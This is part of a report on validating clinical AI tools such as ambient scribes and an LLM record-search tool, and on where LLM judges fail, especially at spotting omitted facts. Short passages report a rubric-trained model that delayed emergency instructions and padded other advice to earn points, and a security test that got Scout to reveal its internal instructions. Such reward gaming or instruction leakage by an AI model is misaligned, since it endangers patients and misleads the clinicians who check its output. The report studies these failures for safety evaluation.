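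Simulation can supply difficult cases that are rare in a short sample of real visits. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, the Veterans Health Administration had 16 clinicians from four specialties see actors over three days in February 2025 while two ambient scribes recorded the same encounters. Some scenarios included an interpreter, a family member or noisy interruptions. Such simulations can show whether a scribe works when an interpreter is present, but not how often it fails in routine care.

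A hospital can test a tool that drafts replies to patients by running it on old messages. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Johns Hopkins that runs an LLM on real messages outside the live record. Researchers loaded 6,941 messages from 497 older adults and could compare prompts. Some drafts were long and generic and missed the patient's concern. The model also sometimes attributed a patient's message to a relative because the patient had mentioned one.

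The Johns Hopkins team didn't measure accuracy, and clinicians who tried the system wanted more context about each patient to judge the outputs. Running the model cost at most about $0.044 per message, or roughly $300 for the whole set, so the expensive part of a test is the clinicians' time.

### Judging the outputs

At least two clinicians should judge each output against its source, without knowing which product or version produced it. If the test includes notes written by people, the reviewers shouldn't know which ones those are. They also need a rubric, a written guide that defines each kind of error and its severity, with examples. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, the share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% when the reviewing model had to count even minor errors. The hospital must therefore settle the rubric before testing and keep it for later tests. An AI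 judge might grade more outputs, but the hospital would have to validate it too.

The hospital then measures how well the reviewers agree. Imagine that two doctors judge 100 notes and each flags ten as seriously faulty. They both flag the same six, so each also flags four that the other passes. They agree on 92 notes, which sounds excellent, but they would agree on 82 by chance alone (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

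kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the doctors agree on only six of the 14 notes that either of them flagged. They should discuss the other eight, clarify the rubric and try the revised rubric on new notes before the main test.

### Setting the pass mark

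The hospital should set its pass mark before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent months choosing a product tend to excuse its errors. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend that clinicians and developers together set thresholds based on the clinical risk of each use, instead of adopting a universal figure.

To decide whether a tool passes, a hospital can set a fixed limit, such as unacceptable errors in no more than 1% of drafts, or compare the tool with current practice. In a non-inferiority test, the hospital decides in advance how much worse than usual practice the tool can be and still pass. A comparison is fairer when the tool replaces error-prone work, but someone has to judge the clinicians' own notes by the same rubric.

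### What can 100 notes prove?

If a tool makes a serious error in a proportion p of its notes, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 notes is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A sample of 100 notes without a serious error therefore rules out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. For 300 notes, the limit is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of notes gives the approximate limit, a shortcut known as the "rule of three".

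The table gives the highest true rate that remains plausible (the one-sided 95% upper limit) after reviewers find no, one or two serious errors.

| Notes checked | No errors found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 24% | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

If a hospital's doctors sign 10,000 notes a day and 1% of the drafts are seriously faulty, that is 100 seriously faulty drafts a day. A test of 300 notes that finds no serious faults can't rule out a rate that high.

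The limits hold only if reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the true rate could be as high as about 3 / (300 × 0.6) = 1.7% even when they find no serious errors in a sample of 300. The sample must also be random, so the calculation doesn't apply to a supplier's demonstration or to cases that enthusiastic doctors picked.

The same formula can test whether a clean result was luck. Penda Health's internal audit found no harmful advice in 100 cases. At the rate of harmful advice that Agweyu and colleagues found there, the chance of that result was about 1 in 3,500, so the auditors probably judged by a different standard or reviewed different kinds of cases.

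Small tests can also reject good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of a 1% limit, will fail 45% of the time if the hospital allows no errors in 300 notes. Allowing up to two errors in 630 notes gives the same assurance about the 1% limit, and the tool will pass about 87% of the time, but reviewers must read more than twice as many notes.

### Checking subgroups

The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. To support a 1% limit for each of four languages, a hospital needs 300 clean notes per language, or 1,200 in all. If it also wants to support that limit for each of three specialties within each language, it needs 3,600 in all. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a note, 300 notes take 100 hours of reviewer time and 3,600 take 1,200 hours.

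Showing that a tool works less well for one group also takes a large sample. If the true error rates are 2% in one group and 6% in another, the hospital needs about 370 notes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

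Few hospitals can do all this, so it makes sense to take large samples from the few groups where failure is most likely or most dangerous, and smaller samples from the others to look for obvious problems. The test report should state the highest error rate that the sample can't rule out for each group. If it said only "no errors found", readers might not realize that fifteen clean notes from interpreted visits are still consistent with an error rate as high as 18%.

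### Running the tool silently

A tool that passes tests on old or simulated cases can then run in silent mode. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, this stage shows how a system performs with the real mix of cases and working conditions, which older data may not capture. For drafted replies, the software can write a draft for each new message while staff answer as usual. For a scribe, doctors keep writing their own notes, and reviewers later compare the doctors' notes and the scribe's notes with the transcript. Patients still need to know that they are being recorded.

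The best-documented silent runs involve predictive AI. For *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model on 1,052 admissions over six months. It predicted how long each child would stay, which they could compare with the actual stay. A silent run of an AI scribe has no such outcome to compare with its notes, so clinicians have to read a sample of them.

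*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared an LLM's antibiotic choices with clinicians' choices for 493 past admissions. The LLM's choices matched the researchers' prescribing rules more often than the clinicians' did. The paper warns that this isn't evidence of safety or clinical superiority, because nobody measured what would have happened to the patients, and recommends a silent test on new cases next.

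Silent mode also can't show how clinicians respond to the tool. They may correct its errors, miss them or start asking it for things nobody tested.

### Testing clinician and tool together

The patient's care depends on what the clinician does with a draft, so the hospital should measure errors in the final text as well as in the draft. Suppose product A makes serious errors in 3% of drafts and reviewers catch a fifth of them, leaving errors in 2.4% of final texts. Product B makes serious errors in 5% of drafts, but they are easier to see and reviewers catch three-fifths, leaving 2.0%. A test of the drafts alone would favour A, even though B leaves fewer errors in the final text.

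Testing an LLM together with the clinicians who use it can reveal failures and benefits that a test of its advice alone would miss. In the review by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians kept fewer than half of the harmful LLM recommendations out of the final notes, and they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters. But of the encounters where they did amend the notes, 12.1% had an initial risk that was gone from the final version.

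A hospital can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by adding known errors to drafts in a simulation, as Biro and colleagues did. It should never add errors to drafts for real patients. Fifty added errors give only a rough estimate. If clinicians catch 15 of them, the true share could be from about 19% to 44%. The simulation should also include cases that clinicians handle without AI, so that the hospital can see whether the tool reduces total errors.

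### The pilot and the decision

In a pilot, a few clinicians use the tool in real care, and reviewers compare a random sample of their drafts and signed notes with the sources. The pilot should include doctors who are busy or sceptical as well as volunteers who like new technology. Reviewers should assess the first weeks separately, when people are still learning the tool.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which covers regulated software generally, recommends that organisations set stopping rules in advance. For example, a hospital might stop a pilot if reviewers find a wrong dose in two signed notes. Without such a rule, staff may treat each error as an isolated mistake.

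Users' opinions can help improve a tool, but they don't measure its safety. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* reports how usable and useful clinicians found the drafts in an 11-week pilot at Stanford in early 2025. A hospital needs a separate count of errors, because most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation trusted the AI after missing dangerous mistakes.

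The hospital can approve a tool for only some uses. For example, it can approve a scribe for adult clinics but withhold it from paediatrics until the scribe has been tested on enough visits with children. The hospital should record the approved use, the model and prompt versions, and the name of the person who can switch the tool off.

### When should the hospital test again?

A reference set makes retesting quicker because clinicians have already agreed on what a good output must contain. The hospital runs the same cases on the old and new versions and compares the outputs. It should run each case several times because the same input can produce different outputs. If a case fails in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem and five runs have a 41% chance.

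A hospital should retest a tool whenever the model, prompt, template or patient group changes, or when there is a change in what the tool reads, such as a new version of the medication list. Suppliers can do some of this testing before they release a change. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* how Canvas Medical, which employs several of them, runs controlled experiments before it deploys changes.

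*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that suppliers can change a system's instructions, its document search or how it routes requests between models without changing the model's public name. A hospital may not know to retest after such a change, so scheduled retests serve as a backup.

How often to test depends partly on how many drafts the tool produces. In the invented hospital with 500 doctors, an unannounced update raised the number of faulty drafts from 50 to 100 a day. If updates arrive at random, a quarterly test comes on average about 32 working days after the change, when the tool has already produced about 1,600 extra faulty drafts. A monthly test cuts that to about 550, provided it detects the change. A random sample of 300 notes could easily miss it, because the sample would contain one or two faulty drafts before the update and about three after, a difference that could be due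 to chance. The reference set should therefore include many difficult cases, where a decline is more likely to show. Continuous statistical monitoring can add evidence between tests.

A fixed test set also goes out of date as new drugs, templates and kinds of patients appear, and a supplier that has seen the cases may tune its product to them. The hospital should keep the set private, replace some cases each year and also test the tool on fresh cases whenever it reruns the set. If results get worse on both the old and fresh cases, the tool has probably changed. If they get worse only on the fresh cases, the patients or the way clinicians use the tool may have changed.

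The schedule below is an example for a busy scribe and has not been tested.

| Occasion | Reference set | Fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Rerun all cases several times | Read a small random sample |
| Change of model or prompt | Compare old and new versions before release | Run the new version silently |
| New template | Rerun cases with the new template | Sample the clinics that use it |
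| New language, specialty or patient group | Add cases from the group | Validate the tool for that group |
| Every year | Replace some of the cases | Repeat the full stratified test |

### What do the Joint Commission and CHAI ask for?

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released joint guidance on 17 September 2025, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. The Joint Commission is the main US hospital accreditor, and CHAI is a clinician-led group that includes industry.

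*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, covers testing mainly under two of its seven areas, quality monitoring and bias assessment. Under this guidance, hospitals should ask suppliers before buying a tool how they tested it, how they checked it for bias, and whether they will validate or tune it on a sample that represents local use. Hospitals should also check that tools have been tested on local data, and look for bias before and after deployment.

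Once a tool is in use, the two organisations want hospitals to validate it regularly and name the people responsible. They recommend more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, and an agreed way for suppliers to report changes that might need an unplanned check. They don't specify a sample size, a pass mark or an interval.

They also suggest that hospitals can check tools for administrative or documentation tasks periodically. That is reasonable for scheduling software but not enough for an AI scribe, because a wrong dose in a note can influence the next prescription.

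More detailed advice followed on 27 May, when CHAI (2026) released playbooks covering eight areas, including risk assessment, suppliers and the management of a tool from approval to retirement. CHAI says more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification assesses a hospital's governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training, but doesn't certify individual AI products. A certified hospital may have a good process for testing scribes, but the certification doesn't assess the accuracy of the scribe the hospital uses.

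CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide presentation from July, sets out much the same sequence as this section: local validation, silent evaluation, a small pilot and wider deployment. It also includes a risk-grading tool, and one of the tool's several criteria gives the lowest risk rating to systems whose output an expert always reviews before anyone acts on it. The evidence that reviewers miss errors is a reason to give this criterion little weight unless the hospital has measured how well its reviewers perform.

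### How Duke tested its record-search tool

Duke University Health System's innovation institute built Scout, an LLM tool that answers questions about one patient's record and gives a citation for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Duke's own account, describes in unusual detail how Scout moved from a trial to general use in about ten months.

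Before Scout's general release, Duke tested how clinicians performed when using it. The randomised crossover trial ran from September to December 2025 in seven specialties, and clinicians worked both with and without Scout, in random order. They completed tasks 37.6% faster with it. Evaluators who didn't know which answers came from work with Scout judged accuracy, completeness and relevance. Completeness was better with Scout, and all three measures met the non-inferiority margins Duke had set in advance, which limited how much worse the results with Scout could be.

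A manual review of 187 claims in Scout's answers found no fabrications. By the same calculation as before, up to 1.6% of claims could still be fabricated. If each answer contained ten claims and errors were independent, as many as 15% of answers could include a fabrication. The true rate may be far lower, but a sample of 187 claims is too small to confirm that.

Duke also began a limited launch in September 2025, giving early access to 213 staff across more than 20 specialties who had worked with the institute before. Some staff were therefore using Scout on real records before the trial had finished, under a research protocol with consent and training. Duke later added more specialties, such as psychiatry and cardiology.

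Duke spent the first months of 2026 on a security review. Testers failed to extract other patients' data, but they found a trick that revealed more of Scout's internal instructions than intended. Duke fixed this and other problems before the wider rollout. Its compliance office and the committee that oversees algorithms for clinical decisions gave their confirmation in April.

On 9 July, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, with a training course of about 11 minutes. Weekly users rose from 317 in the week before launch week to 1,299 in the week after. From September 2025 to early August 2026, users entered 46,485 different prompts, including requests to draft notes. No trial could cover that variety, which is a reason to keep sampling real use.

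Between May and July, Duke also phased out the option to search a patient's entire record and replaced it with a two-year limit. In May, almost a third of tasks had used the full record. A shorter search could miss an old allergy or operation, so a change like this should trigger a retest. The deployment study didn't reassess accuracy, so it can't show whether omissions increased. The same institute built, ran and evaluated Scout, so an independent repeat of the trial would make the results more convincing.

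### Can a small hospital do the same?

The number of notes needed to support a given limit barely depends on the size of the hospital. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a note, 300 notes take 100 hours of clinicians' time. Every test of every tool would therefore require 12 minutes from each doctor in a hospital with 500 doctors, but ten hours from each in a hospital with ten. Notes from small groups of patients also take a long time to collect. A hospital with two interpreted visits a week would need nearly three years to collect 300.

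Richwine and colleagues classed 51% of US hospitals as small, with fewer than 100 beds. After adjusting for factors such as size and membership of a larger system, they found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were no less likely than others to use generative AI. The tools have therefore reached many hospitals without a research institute or a data team. CHAI's presentation lists other difficulties for community health centres, including stretched compliance staff, high turnover and little power to negotiate with suppliers.

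Among hospitals using AI, 61% had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias with their own data, according to research cited by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The research covered predictive models, so the figures may not apply to AI scribes. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. They note that hospitals can rely on state licensing, so they don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch.

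Hospitals can share part of the work without waiting for a national system. For example, ten similar hospitals using the same scribe, rubric and settings could each contribute 30 random notes. If none of the 300 notes had a serious error, the average serious-error rate across the ten hospitals would probably be below about 1%, although one hospital's rate could still be much higher than the rest.

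If a hospital checks 30 of its own notes and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, so the check can't show that its scribe is safe. But it is likely to reveal a large local fault. If a badly designed template spoils one note in ten, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one spoiled note. Two doctors could read all 30 in an afternoon.

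## Can another AI model do the checking?

AI judges can read every note a hospital produces, and in some studies they agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with each other. But they detect false statements far more reliably than omissions, and a judge can have a high agreement rate while missing every dangerous note. AI judges can add to clinicians' checks but can't replace them, especially when a team uses the judges' scores to decide how a tool will write.

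The main reason for using judges is the volume of notes. One supplier's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026). At ten minutes per note, checking a million notes would take about 167,000 hours, a full working week for more than 4,000 clinicians.

### How an AI judge works

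The judge is an LLM that receives a source, an output and a rubric, and returns a verdict. For the visit note described earlier, the source is the transcript and the output is the draft. Under the rubric, the judge might check whether the draft includes an examination that never took place and whether it lists every change of medicine. The verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two drafts, often with a written reason.

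An ordinary program can do some checks, such as testing the arithmetic of a dose against a fixed rule. An AI judge is useful when the check requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a note captures why a patient stopped taking a tablet.

An AI judge can easily miss a problem that its rubric doesn't cover. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note can pass if the rubric has no question about follow-up instructions.

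Judges also have biases unrelated to clinical quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and list several, including preferences for the first of two answers, for longer answers and for text from models related to the judge. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, measured the effect of answer order at a German university hospital by showing six models pairs of discharge summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the model. A hospital can reduce this effect by running each comparison in both orders.

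### What happens to the score?

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on what people do with its verdicts. Some judges are used only for reporting. For example, a hospital might have one score a thousand notes a month and show the average on a dashboard. Wrong scores will mislead people who read the dashboard, but every note still gets the same review it would have had without the judge.

Other AI judges are used to select which cases clinicians review. A clinic might send the notes that the judge flags to a second reader and accept the rest without that review. An error that the judge misses then gets less human attention than it would have without the judge.

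A judge's scores can also shape the tool. A supplier might test 20 prompts and release the one with the highest score, or train the model to write notes that score well. The judge's mistakes can then affect every note the new version writes. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a team is using the judge to select a version whenever it compares versions by score and keeps the best one, even if the team calls the exercise something else.

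### Where judges agree with clinicians

The best-known favourable result comes from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, in which Croxford and colleagues had several LLMs score summaries of patient records with a rubric that clinicians had also used. The best model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Artificial Authority*, a paper on LLM judges in healthcare, reports that the model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

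AI judges also do well at checking individual facts. Pakull and colleagues cite a study in which a judge agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between any two clinicians was 88.5%. This is a favourable task for a judge because each statement is short and the judge only has to decide whether the record supports it.

AI judges and physicians can rate answers to patients' questions similarly when the categories are clear. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between its judge and physicians on answers to questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852. In the studies from Li and colleagues' review that compared judges with people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

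These results are reasonable grounds for using judges to find false statements in more notes than people could read. They provide less evidence that judges can find omissions, which outnumber fabrications in most human audits of scribes.

### Can a judge notice what is missing?

The team that audited the three scribes also tested whether another AI model can check notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues released 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

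The team had to build the clean notes because existing ones weren't reliable enough. They audited 98 clinician-written notes from public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every one. A judge that correctly flagged one of these discrepancies could have been marked wrong. The team therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and then removed or changed one fact at a time.

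The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices. The judge was prompted to check only that the transcript supported everything in the note, or to check for important omissions as well. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It was run either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

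Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, where there is no error-free copy of the note to compare with. When judges saw one note at a time, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of error-free notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of error-free notes.

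Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and using software to search for a better prompt didn't solve the problem. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes, without making it better at telling flawed notes from clean ones. Two of the designs showed the same weakness when run on another company's model.

### Why does a list of facts help?

An AI judge, like a human reader, can check a false statement in a draft against the transcript, but if the draft omits a drug allergy, there is no statement to check. Asking the judge "is anything missing?" doesn't tell it what to look for.

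Fox and colleagues got better results by turning that question into many smaller ones. Their pipeline works in steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others. About 38 facts remain per consultation.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note, for example "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"
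4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The list alone provides only part of the benefit. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786 on the same pairs.

The last step matters because omitting one fact out of 38 barely changes the average, even if that fact is an allergy. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

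The other method that worked uses a single prompt that has the model list the facts and check them itself. Prompt-search software wrote the prompt, but the method worked only after the researchers let the model reason at greater length. It costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
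|---|---|---|
| Best of the designs that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no design that flagged the most | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods still miss most omissions. They do better on omissions graded critical, of which the pipeline caught 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. They almost always fail when a fact is missing from its own section but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor may still find the fact by reading the whole note, but will miss it if they look only under "Allergies".

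Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, close to the share that two audits found. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would flag about 37 of those notes and 23 others. At ten minutes each, a clinician could read the 60 flagged notes in about ten hours and would find about 37 with an omission, compared with about nine in 60 notes chosen at random. But the other 113 notes with an omission would pass. About 12% of the notes that passed would have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes, so a pass is very little evidence that a note has no omission.

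### From constructed notes to real ones

The rates in the table come from notes with one planted error each. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes, of which 87 had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the rest, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out many small things, so they trigger more flags whether or not they have a verified omission. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit used strict criteria for counting errors.

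After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold on its own notes, after clinicians had checked some of them. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and for 34 of them a flag named the omission the audit had found, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

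In this study, no independent clinicians labelled the omissions, and the physician who checked samples of the work is a co-author. The team also has the same commercial interest as in its scribe audit, although its own production judge did badly too, scoring 0.518 on omissions. That judge's instructions were to ignore omissions, but an instruction to report them raised the score only to 0.556. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of chatbot answers, also found judges weak at detecting missing information.

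People miss omissions too. The physicians in the messaging simulation caught about a third of the faulty drafts, close to the rate for the better AI judges. The simulation used a different task and only four errors, so we can't tell from it whether physicians or AI judges are better. Still, the similar rates suggest that a weak judge could help a weak human reviewer if they miss different errors and the reviewer doesn't check less carefully because the judge has passed the note.

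### How can 90% agreement hide every failure?

Studies of AI judges often report their rate of agreement with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues use a constructed example to show that this rate can be high even when the judge misses unsafe notes. In the example, a judge and clinicians check whether each of 100 notes keeps an emergency instruction. The judge misses five notes that omit the instruction and wrongly flags five that keep it, so the judge and clinicians agree on 90. The table shows the calculation.

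| | Unsafe notes are common | Unsafe notes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the judge catches | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe notes the judge misses | 5 | 5 |
| Safe notes the judge flags | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

When unsafe notes are rare, nearly all the agreement comes from safe notes that both the AI checker and the clinicians pass. A program that passed every note unread would agree with the clinicians 95% of the time. Serious errors are rare in clinical notes, so the right-hand column will usually apply to hospitals.

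Statistics that correct for chance don't always solve this. In a second example, Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. Judge A misses all five unsafe notes, while Judge B catches all five but wrongly flags five safe ones. Cohen's kappa separates them clearly, at 0 for A and 0.64 for B. But Gwet's AC1, another common measure, is 0.95 for A and 0.94 for B, so the judge that misses every unsafe note scores slightly higher.

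The German audit found something similar with real judges. Pakull and colleagues had six AI models look for errors in letters to cancer patients. The median AC1 was high, about 0.84, but the judges' sensitivity to clinically harmful errors ranged from 13% to 90%. The most sensitive judge had the lowest AC1, 0.52, because it also flagged many sound passages. A hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would have rejected the one that missed the fewest harmful errors. All six models can run on a hospital's own computers, and the leading commercial models might do better.

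Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, in an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system by Gershon and colleagues, the AI judges agreed with physicians when both rated the safety of answers on a graded scale. But when the prompt asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so their sensitivity for unsafe answers was at most 11%. The judges may have ranked the answers in roughly the right order but set the passing threshold too low. A hospital that had validated only the graded scores would not have known about this problem when it switched to pass or fail.

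In that evaluation, panels of different judge models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. If several models miss the same errors, their agreement doesn't show that the output is correct.

A low miss rate can also mislead if it has the wrong denominator. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a "critical miss rate" of 0.17%, meaning that the judge gave top marks to an inaccurate answer in two cases out of 1,200. But those 1,200 include all the accurate answers. If only ten answers had been inaccurate, the judge would have missed a fifth of them. A hospital needs to know what share of the faulty outputs the judge missed.

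### Can a judge choose which cases clinicians read?

If a judge could flag a small set of outputs that included most of the faulty ones, clinicians could read only that set. DeLucia and colleagues tested this on two collections of chatbot answers to patients' medical questions, one of 540 and the other of 1,281. They used three LLMs and several rubrics.

To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers. They would have done as well by reading a random 90%, so the AI judges saved no work. Giving the judges worked examples made them flag more answers, but it didn't make them better at separating complete answers from incomplete ones.

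Even a correct flag may not help the clinician much. A study that compared only verdicts would count it as a success whenever the judge and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, but their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of those cases. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

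These results may understate what current judges can do, because the strongest of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025. An LLM also produced the reference labels for the larger collection by checking model answers against physicians' criteria. Completeness is also the hardest quality for a judge to assess. Choosing notes for human review by suspected fabrications should work better, but a clinic would still need another way to find omissions in the notes that nobody reads.

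### When the judge's score chooses the tool

Choosing between versions of a tool by an AI judge's score can make the tool worse. In an invented example, prompt A produces a fabrication in 4% of notes and an omission in 10%, while prompt B produces a fabrication in 2% and an omission in 14%. No note has both. If the judge catches 80% of fabrications and 10% of omissions, it flags 4.2% of A's notes and 3.0% of B's. The team therefore chooses B, even though 16% of B's notes have an error, compared with 14% of A's.

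The process in this example unintentionally replaced fabrications with omissions because the judge could detect fabrications but missed most omissions. Repeating the process makes the problem worse, because each round selects for prompts that swap errors the judge detects for errors it misses. A prompt that makes notes shorter might do this, since shorter notes contain fewer statements for the judge to fault.

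The German audit suggests that such choices could often differ from experts' choices. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with one of the better-aligned judges, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 66.3%. On summaries of clinical reports, the judge also tended to give higher scores than the experts for accuracy and lower scores for thoroughness. A team that followed the judge's scores could choose text that reads well but omits information.

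Training on a judge's scores carries the same risk. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model earned points for each item on a rubric. The trained model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that the training hadn't used. In another study, a prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to a judge from another company. The prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

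Several of these studies are preprints, and the two on training with rubrics didn't measure harm to patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues also found several clinical models that did better on benchmarks with judge-based training. But they found no study that used clinical measures independent of the judge to compare training on a judge's labels with training on clinicians' labels.

A team can also pick a prompt that scored well by luck. When Fox and colleagues used software to improve their fact-checking prompt, the chosen version scored 5.2 points above the original on the cases used to choose it, but 2.3 points below it on new ones. The more versions a team tries on the same cases, the more likely the best-scoring one merely suits those cases.

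### What clinicians still have to test

Validating a judge is separate from validating a change that the judge recommends. To validate the judge, several clinicians apply its rubric to the same cases without seeing its verdicts or each other's. The validation report should give the judge's sensitivity and false alarms for each kind of error, with the counts. The team also has to finalize the judge's model, prompt and rubric before the test, because a small change to the instruction can greatly change the results, as it did in the audit of three scribes.

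Clinicians won't always agree on the answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which three academic urologists reviewed an AI auditor's flags on 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. Clinicians can settle some disagreements, such as whether a note records an allergy, by checking the transcript. On other questions, such as whether a note is complete enough, several answers may be defensible, and the test can show only whether the AI judge's answer falls within the range of the clinicians' answers.

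Measuring sensitivity takes many notes because only the faulty ones count towards it. If 5% of notes are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains about ten. A judge that catches nine of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Finding 100 faulty notes would mean reading about 2,000, which would take one reviewer some 330 hours at ten minutes per note. Planting errors takes less time, but experience with real scribe notes shows that the results may not carry over.

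Once the judge is in use, clinicians need to read a random sample of the notes it passes. Reading only the flagged notes can reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed. The reviewers shouldn't know the judge's verdicts, since a "pass" could sway them as the made-up suggestions swayed the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

If a team used the judge to help choose a new prompt or train a new model, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version directly with the old one on cases not used in development. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the version, and shouldn't know which version produced each text. The team sets the pass mark beforehand and counts harms separately, so that better style can't offset an omitted emergency instruction. Once the team uses the results to revise the tool, those cases are no longer independent,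 and the next version needs new ones. For a small, low-risk change, a blinded comparison and a monitored rollout may be enough. A broad change that could cause serious harm and would be hard to reverse needs a test in real clinical work.

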